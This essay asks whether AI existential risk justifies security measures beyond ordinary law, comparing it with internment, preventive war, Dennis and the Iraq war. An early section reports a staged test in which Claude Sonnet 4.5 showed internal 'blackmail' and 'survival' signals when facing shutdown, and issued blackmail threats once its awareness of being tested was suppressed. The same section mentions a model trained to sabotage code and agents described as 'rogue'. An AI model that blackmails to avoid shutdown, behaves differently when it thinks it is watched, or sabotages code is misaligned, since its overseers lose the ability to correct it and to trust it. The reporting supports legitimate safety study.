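# Does existential risk from AI differ in kind from past security justifications?

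## What is the disagreement about?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. Most work on the subject is about how likely this is and how engineers might prevent it. A separate dispute is about what measures the danger would justify. During wars and terrorist campaigns, governments have often argued that a threat was too grave for ordinary rules. They have then taken exceptional measures, meaning acts allowed only because of a claimed emergency, such as detention without trial or a preventive strike. Some writers hold that AI is a different kind of danger, which the rules made for earlier dangers do not fit. Others think this is the same argument governments made about earlier threats, now applied to AI.

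A test from July 2026 illustrates the dispute. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading part of the internal activity of Claude, the company's language model. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, researchers find the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They can then list which patterns are active at a given moment. They applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Before the model had written anything, the emails about the affair activated the patterns for "leverage" and "blackmail", and the shutdown notice activated those for "threat" and "survival".

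Suppose the patterns pointed to the release of an engineered virus. The people watching would have to decide whether to act on a possible plan that nobody has begun to carry out.

In the unmodified test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail, so anyone who had treated the lens reading as proof would have wrongly identified a harmless system as a threat. A person who read those emails might think of blackmail too, without any wish to commit it. But "fake" and "fictional" were also active, and when the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being tested, the threats appeared. The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude's unspoken thoughts* reports none in 180 runs before the change and 13 after it. The lens gave a clearer result on a model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, where "secretly" and "fraud" were active even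 on ordinary requests with unremarkable output.

With people, it is also possible to make the opposite error and miss a real threat. In June 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned a Canadian user's account after an automated system flagged it and staff reviewed it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning", so the company did not go to the police. About eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the 18-year-old suspect killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under its present, more flexible criteria.

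### Why the law waits for an act

Criminal law has a settled rule on punishment in such cases. Under the overt-act requirement, the state may not punish anyone for an intention until that person has taken some outward step to carry it out. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, notes that this holds even for attempts and conspiracies. The rule leaves many other responses open. OpenAI could close the account without an overt act, and a company can switch off a model it distrusts.

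The usual defence of the rule begins with the fact that people change their minds. *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (Mendlow, 2018) examines at length the work of the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, who argues that the law must leave an intending criminal a *locus poenitentiae*, a chance to repent. Punishing sooner treats a responsible adult as someone who can no longer be reasoned with. Intentions are also hard to prove. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that "no temporal tribunal can search the heart", and a diary entry may record a plan, a wish or a daydream. Finally, the power to punish intentions is open to abuse. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that any serious effort to find the guilty would mean "vast incursions into individual privacy and liberty".

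The problem of evidence has arisen in practice. In *Conspiracy and the Fantasy Defense*, Ek discusses Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer whom prosecutors accused of conspiring to kidnap, kill and eat women he knew. Valle's defence was that it had all been fantasy role-play. He was convicted but later acquitted. Because conspiracy is essentially an agreement, the crime can consist of speech alone. Ek proposes a stronger overt-act requirement as a remedy.

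Mendlow thinks the standard reasons against punishing thought prove less than lawyers suppose. Someone who intends to kill is committed to watching for an opportunity and taking it, and people tend to stand by their decisions, so a firm intention may be as dangerous as reckless driving. Proving an intention is hard but possible. We believe a friend who says she will come to lunch before she sets out, if she has kept her word in the past. The risk of oppressive policing is real, but in Mendlow's view it gives the state a reason to act *as if* punishing thought were wrong, without showing that each person so punished suffers an injustice.

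Mendlow's own explanation starts from a right to mental integrity, which is a right against direct and forcible manipulation of one's mind. He adds that the state may punish only the kinds of wrong that it could, in principle, stop by direct force. Since the state may not forcibly remove an intention from a person's mind, it may not punish the intention either.

The choice between these explanations matters for AI because the standard reasons depend on facts that could change. Better instruments could make the evidence strong, and a machine's goals might prove steadier than a person's. Mendlow's reason would still apply to humans even if both happened. It is much less clear whether it applies to machines at all, since Anthropic's researchers routinely edit Claude's internal patterns. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model's answer changed to match.

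English law has an old exception to the rule against punishing thoughts alone. The Treason Act 1351, still in force, makes it treason to "compass or imagine" the death of the king. Hill and Whistler (2022), in *Thought Crime and the Treason Act 1351*, argue that the offence is the mental state itself, and that the overt act the statute also requires is not part of the crime. Critics similarly complain that some modern terrorism laws nominally punish conduct but in fact punish intentions. Mendlow, in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* (2020), thinks this complaint deserves to be taken more seriously than it is. The rule has been weakest where governments believe the state's survival is at stake, as with threats to the king's life and terrorism.

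### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, distinguishes existential risk from other disasters by scope, or how many people a danger threatens, and by intensity, or how badly each of them would suffer. An endurable harm is one that victims can recover from or learn to live with, while a terminal harm kills or irreversibly cripples them.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
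|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk, the last cell, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, counts as endurable because humanity as a whole could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that this does not make such events acceptable.

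Probability is a third dimension, and Bostrom defines it broadly, as the best current subjective estimate. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but by this definition the first test was an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. This is a sensible way to make decisions under ignorance, but it also means that a government could truthfully announce an existential risk and later learn that the danger had never existed.

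The best-known account of how AI could cause such a catastrophe has three steps. First, AI systems become able to improve AI, and the improvements compound. Second, this process produces a system far more capable than any human being. Third, if that system's goals differ from the ones its makers intended, people may be unable to stop it. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces the three steps to I. J. Good and Bostrom and criticizes each one.

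*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes sudden, "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones, in which the danger builds up gradually. An existential catastrophe also does not have to kill anyone. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and mentions a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A regime set up to protect the world from AI could meet that description if nobody could ever remove it.

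### The form of a security justification

A security justification is an argument that a grave threat permits measures which ordinary law or morality forbids. It commonly has four parts: a threat, a thing to be protected, a reason why there is no time for normal procedure, and the forbidden measure itself. The measure separates it from a mere warning. "Terrorists may attack the capital" is a warning. Add that the police must therefore hold suspects without trial, starting tonight, and it becomes a security justification. (Scholars call the process by which the public comes to accept such a claim securitization; Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, study it in American statements about AI.)

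Much writing on AI risk stops short of calling for extraordinary measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the danger "unprecedented" and argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. That duty is new, but states regulate routinely. Bostrom went further in 2002. He identified the threat as a major existential risk and humankind as what must be protected, and he argued that action has to come before the first disaster because nobody could learn from it. He wrote that respect for national sovereignty is "not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act, and asked for a willingness to bear moral as well as economic costs.

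The claim behind this is that existential risks are "a different kind of beast". Bostrom infers that people cannot necessarily rely on institutions, moral norms and security policies that grew out of wars, epidemics and industrial accidents. For AI the claim rests on three features:

- irreversibility: the harm would be permanent;
- no second chance: nobody could use the experience of one catastrophe to prevent the next, which in Bostrom's view rules out trial and error;
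- speed: an AI system might act faster than a court or a regulator can respond.

Bostrom's 2002 list does not include speed. Speed is a feature of the sudden route to catastrophe, while a danger that accumulates over years would leave some time for ordinary law to work.

Sceptics answer that governments have called many earlier enemies unprecedented and too dangerous for the courts, and that claims of novelty are a standard part of security justifications. They see the claim about AI as another example and think it deserves the same suspicion as the earlier ones.

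Sceptics are also suspicious of companies that appeal to novelty. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) objects to "AI exceptionalism", the treatment of AI as so novel that ordinary legal obligations no longer apply. Its example is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents developed by OpenAI went onto the internet to examine datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The paper argues that calling the agents "rogue" presented a company's security failure as an unpredictable quirk of the technology. Sceptics object both when an appeal to novelty relieves a company of duties and when it gives a government powers in the name of security, because in each case somebody escapes a rule by describing the situation as new.

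### Three meanings of "different in kind"

Part of the quarrel comes from the phrase itself, which people use for at least three claims.

One claim is that the threat is new because it has a property that no earlier threat had. This is harder to establish for AI than it sounds. Bostrom counts an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union as an existential risk, so AI is not the first human-made danger with permanent and global effects. A better candidate for novelty is that an AI system might form plans and carry them out without a human decision, which no warhead does.

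Another claim is that the magnitude of the harm passes some threshold. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because only the second would prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, the future holds at least 10<sup>16</sup> (ten million billion) lives of normal length.

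The remaining claim is that AI risk changes which rules apply, not only how much weight the danger gets within the same rules. This is the sense of "difference in kind" that matters for exceptional measures. Someone who says that AI risk justifies detention without trial needs this claim, and evidence that the risk is new or large does not establish it.

Novelty does not establish a difference in kind, because every serious threat is new in some respect, and most new properties have no bearing on why a rule exists. For example, the permanence of the harm does not affect the reasons for the overt-act requirement. A man who intends to release a virus that would kill everyone can change his mind, just as a man who intends to rob a bank can. A diary is no better evidence of one plan than of the other, and an official who may jail people for their intentions can abuse that power whatever those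 intentions are.

The argument from magnitude has more force, since everyone agrees that the size of a harm matters. But the existing rules already take account of size. On Duff's view, as Mendlow reports it, the law may punish mere preparation, and not only attempts, when the prospective crime is unusually dangerous or hard to detect. The law may then step in earlier, but Duff still holds that it may not punish bare intention. An enormous harm suspends the rule only if rights give way once enough is at stake. That is a moral claim, and counting future lives cannot prove it. Those who accept it may still owe something to the person whose rights are overridden. Mendlow compares punishment for thought with torture, which a state might have vital reasons to use in some extreme case but which would still grievously wrong the victim.

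A sound argument for changing a particular rule would have to show that AI removes or defeats the reasons behind it. Such an argument is at least conceivable. Under the overt-act requirement, the state can wait for a first outward step because the police normally have time to make an arrest before the harm occurs. If an AI system could take that step and complete the catastrophe within the same minute, the police would not have that time.

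## How were exceptional measures justified in past emergencies?

Sceptics think the argument for exceptional measures against AI repeats the arguments governments made about earlier threats. Testing that means checking whether officials and their advisers claimed at the time that the harm would be permanent, that there would be only one chance to prevent it, or that it would come too fast for normal procedure, and whether they were right. The comparison has to include real dangers, such as the one Britain faced in 1940, because looking only at false alarms would make any new alarm look false.

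### Britain in 1940 and the "supreme emergency"

By the end of June 1940 France had surrendered to Germany, and Britain had no major ally still fighting. Churchill warned Parliament of a new Dark Age, "more sinister, and perhaps more protracted, by the lights of perverted science". In July Hitler ordered his forces to prepare an invasion.

The British government took measures it would hardly have considered in peacetime. Under Regulation 18B, a wartime rule, ministers jailed the fascist leader Oswald Mosley and hundreds of his followers without trial. The police rounded up more than 25,000 Germans, Austrians and Italians living in Britain. France had been an ally until June, but on 3 July 1940 the Royal Navy attacked its fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria to keep the ships out of German hands. The attack killed nearly 1,300 French sailors.

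The alarm was justified, since what Germany did in the countries it occupied, above all the murder of about six million Jews, was as bad as anything people in London feared. The measures look worse in hindsight. Many of the interned foreigners were Jewish refugees from the Nazis, and the government had released most of the internees by 1942. When German troops moved to seize the main French fleet at Toulon in November 1942, the crews sank their own ships. Nobody could have counted on that in 1940, but it suggests that the attack at Mers-el-Kébir was less necessary than it had seemed. Churchill called the detention power "in the highest degree odious" when his government released Mosley in 1943, and ministers did at least revoke the regulation in May 1945.

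The American philosopher Michael Walzer used the same period to ask whether a state may ever do what the rules of war absolutely forbid. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allows it only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Churchill, when the danger is both imminent and exceptional in nature. Losing a war does not count as exceptional, but the enslavement or extermination of a people does. Neither condition is enough alone, because any army about to lose a battle is in imminent danger, and a horrifying danger that is still far off may leave time for another remedy.

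Walzer's example of a forbidden act is the bombing of German cities to kill civilians and break their morale. In late 1940 Britain could reach Germany only with bombers, which at night could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Walzer reluctantly concludes that the decision may have been defensible then, but not once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and a German victory was no longer close. Most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after that point. Walzer holds that the victims keep their rights even during the emergency, and that leaders who override those rights are guilty of a wrong they had to commit. Mendlow takes a similar view of torture.

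Some critics of Walzer's position hold that deliberately killing innocent people is never permissible, and that a rule which lapses when obeying it would do the most harm was never a prohibition. Consequentialists ask why, if outcomes can decide the matter in extreme cases, they should not also decide it in less extreme ones. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* (2004), objects that Walzer offers the exemption to political communities, chiefly states, without showing why other groups in equal danger should not have it. Extending it to them would excuse some terrorism, and Coady would rather abandon the exemption.

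There are also practical objections. The leaders who declare the emergency also judge whether it justifies their own actions, usually on poor information. Walzer's two conditions describe the danger but don't address whether the measure will work. The raids of 1940 and 1941 did little harm to the German war effort.

Walzer raised a further difficulty in his writing on nuclear deterrence, where he said that supreme emergency had become "a permanent condition". He had defended the bombing of cities as an exception lasting months, but a threat that lasts for decades would turn the exception into ordinary policy.

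### The internment of Japanese Americans

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order that let the army exclude anyone it chose from designated areas. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and held them in guarded camps inland. Roughly two-thirds were American citizens.

Officials feared sabotage in support of a Japanese raid or invasion, but they did not claim that the harm would be permanent. Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the region, called the fact that no sabotage had happened "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken".

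DeWitt counted both sabotage and its absence as evidence of guilt, so nothing the internees did could have cleared them. This is a mistake about probability. If an act of sabotage would have made a conspiracy more likely, the absence of sabotage must make one less likely, even if only slightly. Good behaviour can mislead, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did in the staged email test, but Anthropic's researchers had a way to check it that could have cleared the model.

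The government also argued that it had to act quickly. When the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), Justice Hugo Black wrote that the military authorities had considered that "the need for action was great, and time was short". The first version of DeWitt's official report had said that nobody could separate the loyal from the disloyal however long they took, so time was not the problem. War Department officials had the passage rewritten, and the government's lawyers told the courts that there had been no time for individual hearings. The researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found a surviving copy of the original in the 1980s.

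Individual review had been possible. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, reported in January 1942 that only about three percent of residents of Japanese descent might be dangerous. He said the authorities already knew who the worst of them were, and that the government should deal with people one by one. In Hawaii, which Japan had attacked, the army interned only one or two percent of residents of Japanese descent, and no sabotage followed. In 1983, a federal commission attributed the internment to "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". Congress apologized in 1988 and paid each survivor $20,000.

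### Preventive war before the Soviet bomb

The calls for preventive war in the late 1940s are the closest precedent for the argument about AI. They concerned a new technology, and those making them included some of the ablest scientific thinkers of the time.

In *The Atomic Bomb*, written just after the bombing of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) called the prospect for the human race "sombre beyond all precedent" and said that people would either acquire some common sense or all perish. His more detailed forecast, however, included survivors. He expected a war with atomic bombs on both sides to destroy the large cities and leave people living in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages. If some civilized government survived, progress could begin again. Decades later, research on nuclear winter gave reason to expect worse.

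Russell was much firmer in claiming that this was a last chance. Only the United States could make the bomb, and he expected its monopoly to last just a few years. He preferred an international authority that would control all uranium and have the sole right to make atomic weapons, but he thought neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to it. The alternative was for the Americans to use their temporary superiority to force disarmament on everyone except themselves and their close allies. "If one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief", he wrote. He feared that respect for international justice would stop the United States from forcing disarmament, and he urged readers to free themselves from "ancient shibboleths".

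How far Russell went in the next three years is a matter of dispute. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates three positions:

- the West should attack the Soviet Union, now or soon;
- the West should threaten war unless the Soviets accept international controls, and they will probably accept;
- the West should make the same threat although they will probably refuse.

On this reading, Russell publicly held the second position from 1945 to 1947 and never held the first. He took the third only once, in a private letter of May 1948, where he wrote that he did not think the Russians would "yield without war". In *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, Lackey (1984) argues that such distinctions matter little, because an ultimatum requiring a great power to give up its sovereignty amounts to a decision for war. Perkins answers that the Soviets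 would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept their form of government. Whether someone expects the threat to succeed does matter morally, but Russell admitted in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, called for an unconditional attack on the Soviet Union. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957) reports that after the war he urged the United States to build more powerful weapons and use them before the Soviets had any. He believed that world government was inevitable but could not come while Soviet communism ruled half the globe. Blair dates von Neumann's best-known remark to 1950: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, so he was still calling for war after the Soviets had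 the weapon he had wanted to forestall.

Others shared the two men's view. The military historian Gentile describes the idea of preventive war as widespread after 1945, though American leaders, who disliked the thought of striking first, tended to be cryptic about it. According to a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had believed. By 1950 the secretary of the navy was publicly suggesting a "war of aggression for peace", and the air force had suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for offering to destroy Russia's atomic sites within a week.

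Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the reasoning that America's advantage would never again be as large, because a few hundred Soviet bombs would be enough to destroy American industry, however many more bombs America built. The magazine replied that Anderson could hit the factories but not the bombs the Soviets had already made and hidden, which it estimated at 10 to 60, and that the Red Army would meanwhile take Western Europe.

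Russell was right about how soon the Soviets would have a bomb. In November 1945 he told the House of Lords that they would have one within a few years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was saying that they would not have one before 1965. But Russell was badly wrong to expect a short, decisive war. Lackey puts the American stockpile at two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of the strategic bomber force failed to get off the ground. A 1949 military report concluded that even a hundred accurately placed bombs would not stop the Red Army from moving west. The size of the stockpile was a closely kept secret, so Russell could not have known Lackey's figures. Asked in 1948 why he expected a quick victory, he said that "some people who knew" had told him.

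In 1948 he saw a choice between a small war soon, a terrible war later, and submission. He also left out the possibility of armed coexistence, which then lasted four decades. This shows that "now or never" was a mistake, and that von Neumann's remedy would have brought about a certain war to avoid a possible one. It does not prove that the danger was small, since false alarms brought the two sides close to nuclear war more than once and they may have been lucky.

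### Gravity discounted by improbability

The same fear of the Soviet Union produced a legal rule for weighing dangers. In 1948 federal prosecutors indicted the leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. They charged the defendants with conspiring to organize a party that would teach and advocate an overthrow, rather than with planning one, and did not have to prove an overt act. Almost all the defendants received five years in prison.

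In 1919 the Supreme Court had introduced a test under which the state could punish speech only where it created a "clear and present danger" of some serious evil. A majority of the justices declined to apply the test in a 1925 case and upheld the conviction, but later decisions leaned towards it. The defendants argued that a revolution at some unspecified future date was not a present danger. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Dennis et al* (1950), the appeals judge Learned Hand replaced the phrase with a comparison. Courts must ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies the invasion of free speech needed to avoid it. If *P* is the probability of the evil, *G* its gravity and *R* the harm done by the restriction, then the state may act when

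*P* × *G* > *R*.

Hand explained that he had deliberately written "improbability" where others would have written "remoteness". He argued that if two evils are equally likely, preventing the nearer one while tolerating the later one makes sense only if we are indifferent to "those who come after us". In his view, time matters only because predictions grow less reliable and something may intervene. This is a reasonable view, but it removes imminence as a separate requirement, the one that had limited the government's power.

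Rearranged, the formula allows the state to act once *P* is larger than *R* / *G*, so the required probability falls as the evil gets worse. If the evil is a thousand times worse than the restriction, a probability just above one in a thousand is enough. Nobody could say whether the chance of a communist revolution in America was one in a thousand or one in a million, so the result depended on who made the guess. Hand used no numbers. He pointed to the Berlin blockade and the strength of communist parties in Western Europe, and wrote that he could hardly imagine a more probable danger short of "the actual eve of hostilities".

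In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted Hand's test and upheld the convictions. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the government need not "wait until the putsch is about to be executed". He said it was "no answer" that no uprising had been attempted, because the group was ready to attempt one. Parts of his opinion are hard to reconcile. Shortly before adopting Hand's test, which depends on probability, he rejected the probability of success as the criterion, reasoning that even a hopeless uprising would do great damage.

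Justice William Douglas's dissent focused on the lack of evidence. The trial judge had decided that the danger was sufficient, so the jury never considered the question, and the record contained no evidence of how many communists were in the army, the police or the power plants. Douglas called the defendants "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" who had never made a serious showing in any election. He accepted that Russia might well be a threat to world peace, but said this did not show that the defendants were dangerous.

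The fear had some basis. Soviet cables that the American government secretly decrypted, and later published in the 1990s, confirm that party members had helped Soviet espionage. But prosecutors could already charge spying as an ordinary crime. They used the Smith Act against people who taught and organized. After *Dennis*, according to MTSU's *Yates v. United States*, the Justice Department prosecuted another 129 communists and won 96 convictions.

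The U.S. Supreme Court then narrowed the rule in two steps. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), it held that the Smith Act covers urging people to act, now or in the future, but not urging them to believe in something. In a long trial record, the justices found only "a half dozen or so scattered incidents" that could count as a call to action. Prosecutions under the Act almost ceased after that. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that a state may punish advocacy of force only if the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. The decision ended Hand's test after eighteen years and made imminence a separate requirement again, so even a very grave danger could no longer make up for its absence.

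### Iraq and detention after September 2001

International lawyers had commonly accepted that a state may strike first when an attack is visibly about to happen. In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, President George W. Bush's administration proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to terrorists and hostile states that might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. It argued that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of doing nothing, even when the time and place of the attack were uncertain. Hand had made the same change to the law on speech when he stopped considering how far off a danger was. Bostrom published his own case for pre-emptive force, also in 2002.

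The administration applied the idea to Iraq. That September, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said "We don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud", and Bush repeated the image in October. The point is fair in principle, since the first conclusive proof that a country has a nuclear weapon may be its use, but other evidence was available. American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would need until 2007 to 2009 to build a bomb, though it might take less than a year if it obtained the nuclear material abroad. International inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

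The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to find the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, apart from some old shells. Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart the programmes if sanctions ended. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

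Vice President Dick Cheney had by then stated a more extreme rule, according to the journalist Ron Suskind in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001 officials told him that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. He replied that if there was a one percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response".

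Cheney's rule can justify a war that Hand's test would not. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people and has a one percent chance of happening, and that a war to prevent it would kill 5,000. Under Hand's test, the war is unjustified because the attack's expected toll is only 1,000 deaths. Cheney's rule treats the attack as certain, so preventing all 100,000 deaths would justify the war. The rule fails when there are several dangers, because the war may carry a one percent chance of some other disaster, which the government would then have to treat as certain too.

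Officials used similar reasoning to detain people. They expected a second wave of attacks and decided they could not wait for suspects to commit a crime. The Justice Department held 762 foreigners on immigration charges in connection with the September 11 investigation, under a policy of keeping them until the FBI cleared them. Officials had expected clearance to take a few days, but the department's inspector general reported in 2003 that it took an average of 80. At Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, the military eventually held about 780 men. In 2006 the law professor Mark Denbeaux and colleagues analysed the government's summaries for 517 of them. The military had classed only 8 percent of these men as al-Qaeda fighters and had not accused 55 percent of any hostile act against the United States or its allies.

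Some of the detainees were dangerous. American intelligence officials have confirmed that about one in six of the men released from Guantánamo later took part in militant activity. This is a reason to sort the prisoners carefully, which the government resisted. The Supreme Court did not rule that the prisoners had a constitutional right to challenge their detention before a judge until *Boumediene v. Bush* in 2008, more than six years after the first of them arrived.

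In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects. Most of the judges accepted that an emergency existed but found the measure disproportionate and discriminatory, since British suspects stayed free. Lord Hoffmann alone denied that there was an emergency in the legal sense. He wrote that terrorists could kill many people but did not threaten "our existence as a civil community".

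### Comparing the cases

Officials claimed urgency in all of these cases, and it was usually the weakest part of their argument. The army had time to examine Japanese Americans individually, and weapons inspectors had not finished their work when the invasion of Iraq began. Claims of urgency about AI therefore need their own evidence.

Few of these officials, however, claimed that the harm would be irreversible, and those who came closest, in 1940 and 1945, were describing real dangers. So the failures of 1942 and 2003 are weak evidence against the claim that an AI catastrophe would be irreversible. They are better evidence of what governments do with emergency powers, whatever the threat. Even that evidence is biased, because a measure that prevents a disaster can later look like an overreaction.

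| Case | Permanence | Last chance | Speed | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1940 | Partly: a long Dark Age | Yes: invasion would end resistance | Yes | Real danger; mass internment and probably the attack on the French fleet were unnecessary |
| Japanese American internment, 1942 | No | Partly: fear of another surprise attack | Yes, though the first official report denied it | No sabotage; individual review was possible |
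| Preventive war, 1945–1950 | Partly: ruin of civilization, perhaps with recovery | Yes: before the Soviet bomb | Yes, over a few years | Correct about the Soviet bomb; wrong about a short war and about the alternatives |
| *Dennis*, 1948–1951 | Partly: loss of constitutional government | Partly: the party would choose its moment | Yes: the state could not wait for the signal | Real espionage; little evidence of a planned revolution |
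| Iraq, 2002–2003 | No | Yes: proof might come as an explosion | Yes | No nuclear programme and no stockpiles |
| Detention after September 2001 | No | Partly: fear of a second wave | Yes | Some dangerous detainees among many false positives |

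## Does irreversibility set AI risk apart?

The claim that the harm would be permanent is central to the case Bostrom and others make about AI risk, and officials in past emergencies seldom made that claim. This looks like a real difference, but any threat that kills people threatens permanent harm, so whether AI risk is different depends on which kind of permanence Bostrom and others mean.

### Three kinds of permanence

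An individual's death is irreversible. Someone killed in a train bombing loses everything, and no later success against terrorism can restore it. Bostrom also counts permanent brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal harms to a person, so governments can inflict irreversible harm as well as prevent it.

A people or state that is destroyed loses more than the lives of its members. Several American Indian nations no longer exist, and much of what they knew and valued disappeared with them. Walzer's idea of supreme emergency and Lord Hoffmann's judgment on terrorism both depended on whether a threat could cause this kind of loss, so philosophers and lawyers had already considered dangers to the existence of a whole community.

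Extinction or a permanent collapse would end humanity's whole future. After a genocide, other people can record what happened, punish those responsible and try to prevent another, but nobody would remain to do so after extinction.

Writers who call an AI catastrophe irreversible mean that humanity would lose its whole future. Irreversibility sets AI apart from earlier threats only if that loss is much worse than the death of most people now alive, which philosophers dispute, and only if the earlier threats could not have caused it, which scientists dispute.

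### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

The best-known argument that irreversibility sets a risk apart comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. With today's population of about eight billion, the smaller war would leave some 80 million survivors. Counted in deaths alone, the step from peace to that war is 99 times as large as the step from that war to extinction. Parfit nevertheless thought the last step "very much greater", because civilization is only a few thousand years old and might last a billion more, so nearly all of its possible history is still ahead.

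Parfit offered two grounds for this ranking, only one of which depends on adding up happiness. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them, would object that extinction prevents a vast amount of happiness. Other people care little about the total but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world. For them, extinction would be terrible because the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future.

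Most people seem to rank the steps the other way, as Parfit expected. Researchers tested variations of the comparison on 1,251 members of the British public. The first group considered no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of that group thought the step from 80 percent to everyone was the greater one, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. A survey can't settle a moral question, but this one suggests that a government which justified exceptional measures by Parfit's ranking would be relying on a judgment that most of its citizens do not share.

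In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) defends a view on which the absence of people who would otherwise have existed does not make extinction worse. The paper replies to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who regards extinction as the worst practically possible outcome. McMahan uses Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that would make everyone now alive as well off as possible but infertile. The pill harms nobody who exists, but McMahan thinks that taking it would still make things worse, and that the explanation must lie in the people who could have had good lives and never will.

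Roberts agrees that possible people matter for their own sakes and that a good life benefits whoever lives it, but denies that every loss counts morally. Under Roberts's "loss distinction thesis", a loss counts against a future only if the person who suffers it exists in that future. If a car hits a child, the child's loss counts. Someone who was never conceived also misses out, but her loss has no moral weight. On this view, people have no duty to have children, but they must treat any children they have well.

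McMahan argues that this is inconsistent. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to create a child who would be miserable, because of what the child would suffer. Just as much is at stake for a child who would be happy, so failing to create her should also count as bad. Roberts replies that the miserable child exists in the world where she suffers, while the happy child does not exist in the world where she misses out. This reply is consistent, which is enough to show that McMahan has not ruled out Roberts's position, though it is unlikely to persuade anyone who already thinks an empty planet would be a great loss.

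The choice between these views greatly affects the argument about AI. On Roberts's view, a machine that killed everyone would do a terrible wrong to eight billion people, but each would suffer the same kind of loss as a victim of any war. A disaster that killed five billion people would be more than half as bad. On Parfit's view, most of the harm would be the loss of humanity's future, and no war with survivors would be nearly as bad.

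Roberts also mentions a worry that anyone who believes extinction is the worst outcome will find it hard to deny that survival is better, even when it makes life much worse for many people. Roberts sets it aside, but exceptional measures raise exactly this worry.

### Could terrorists or a nuclear war end humanity's future?

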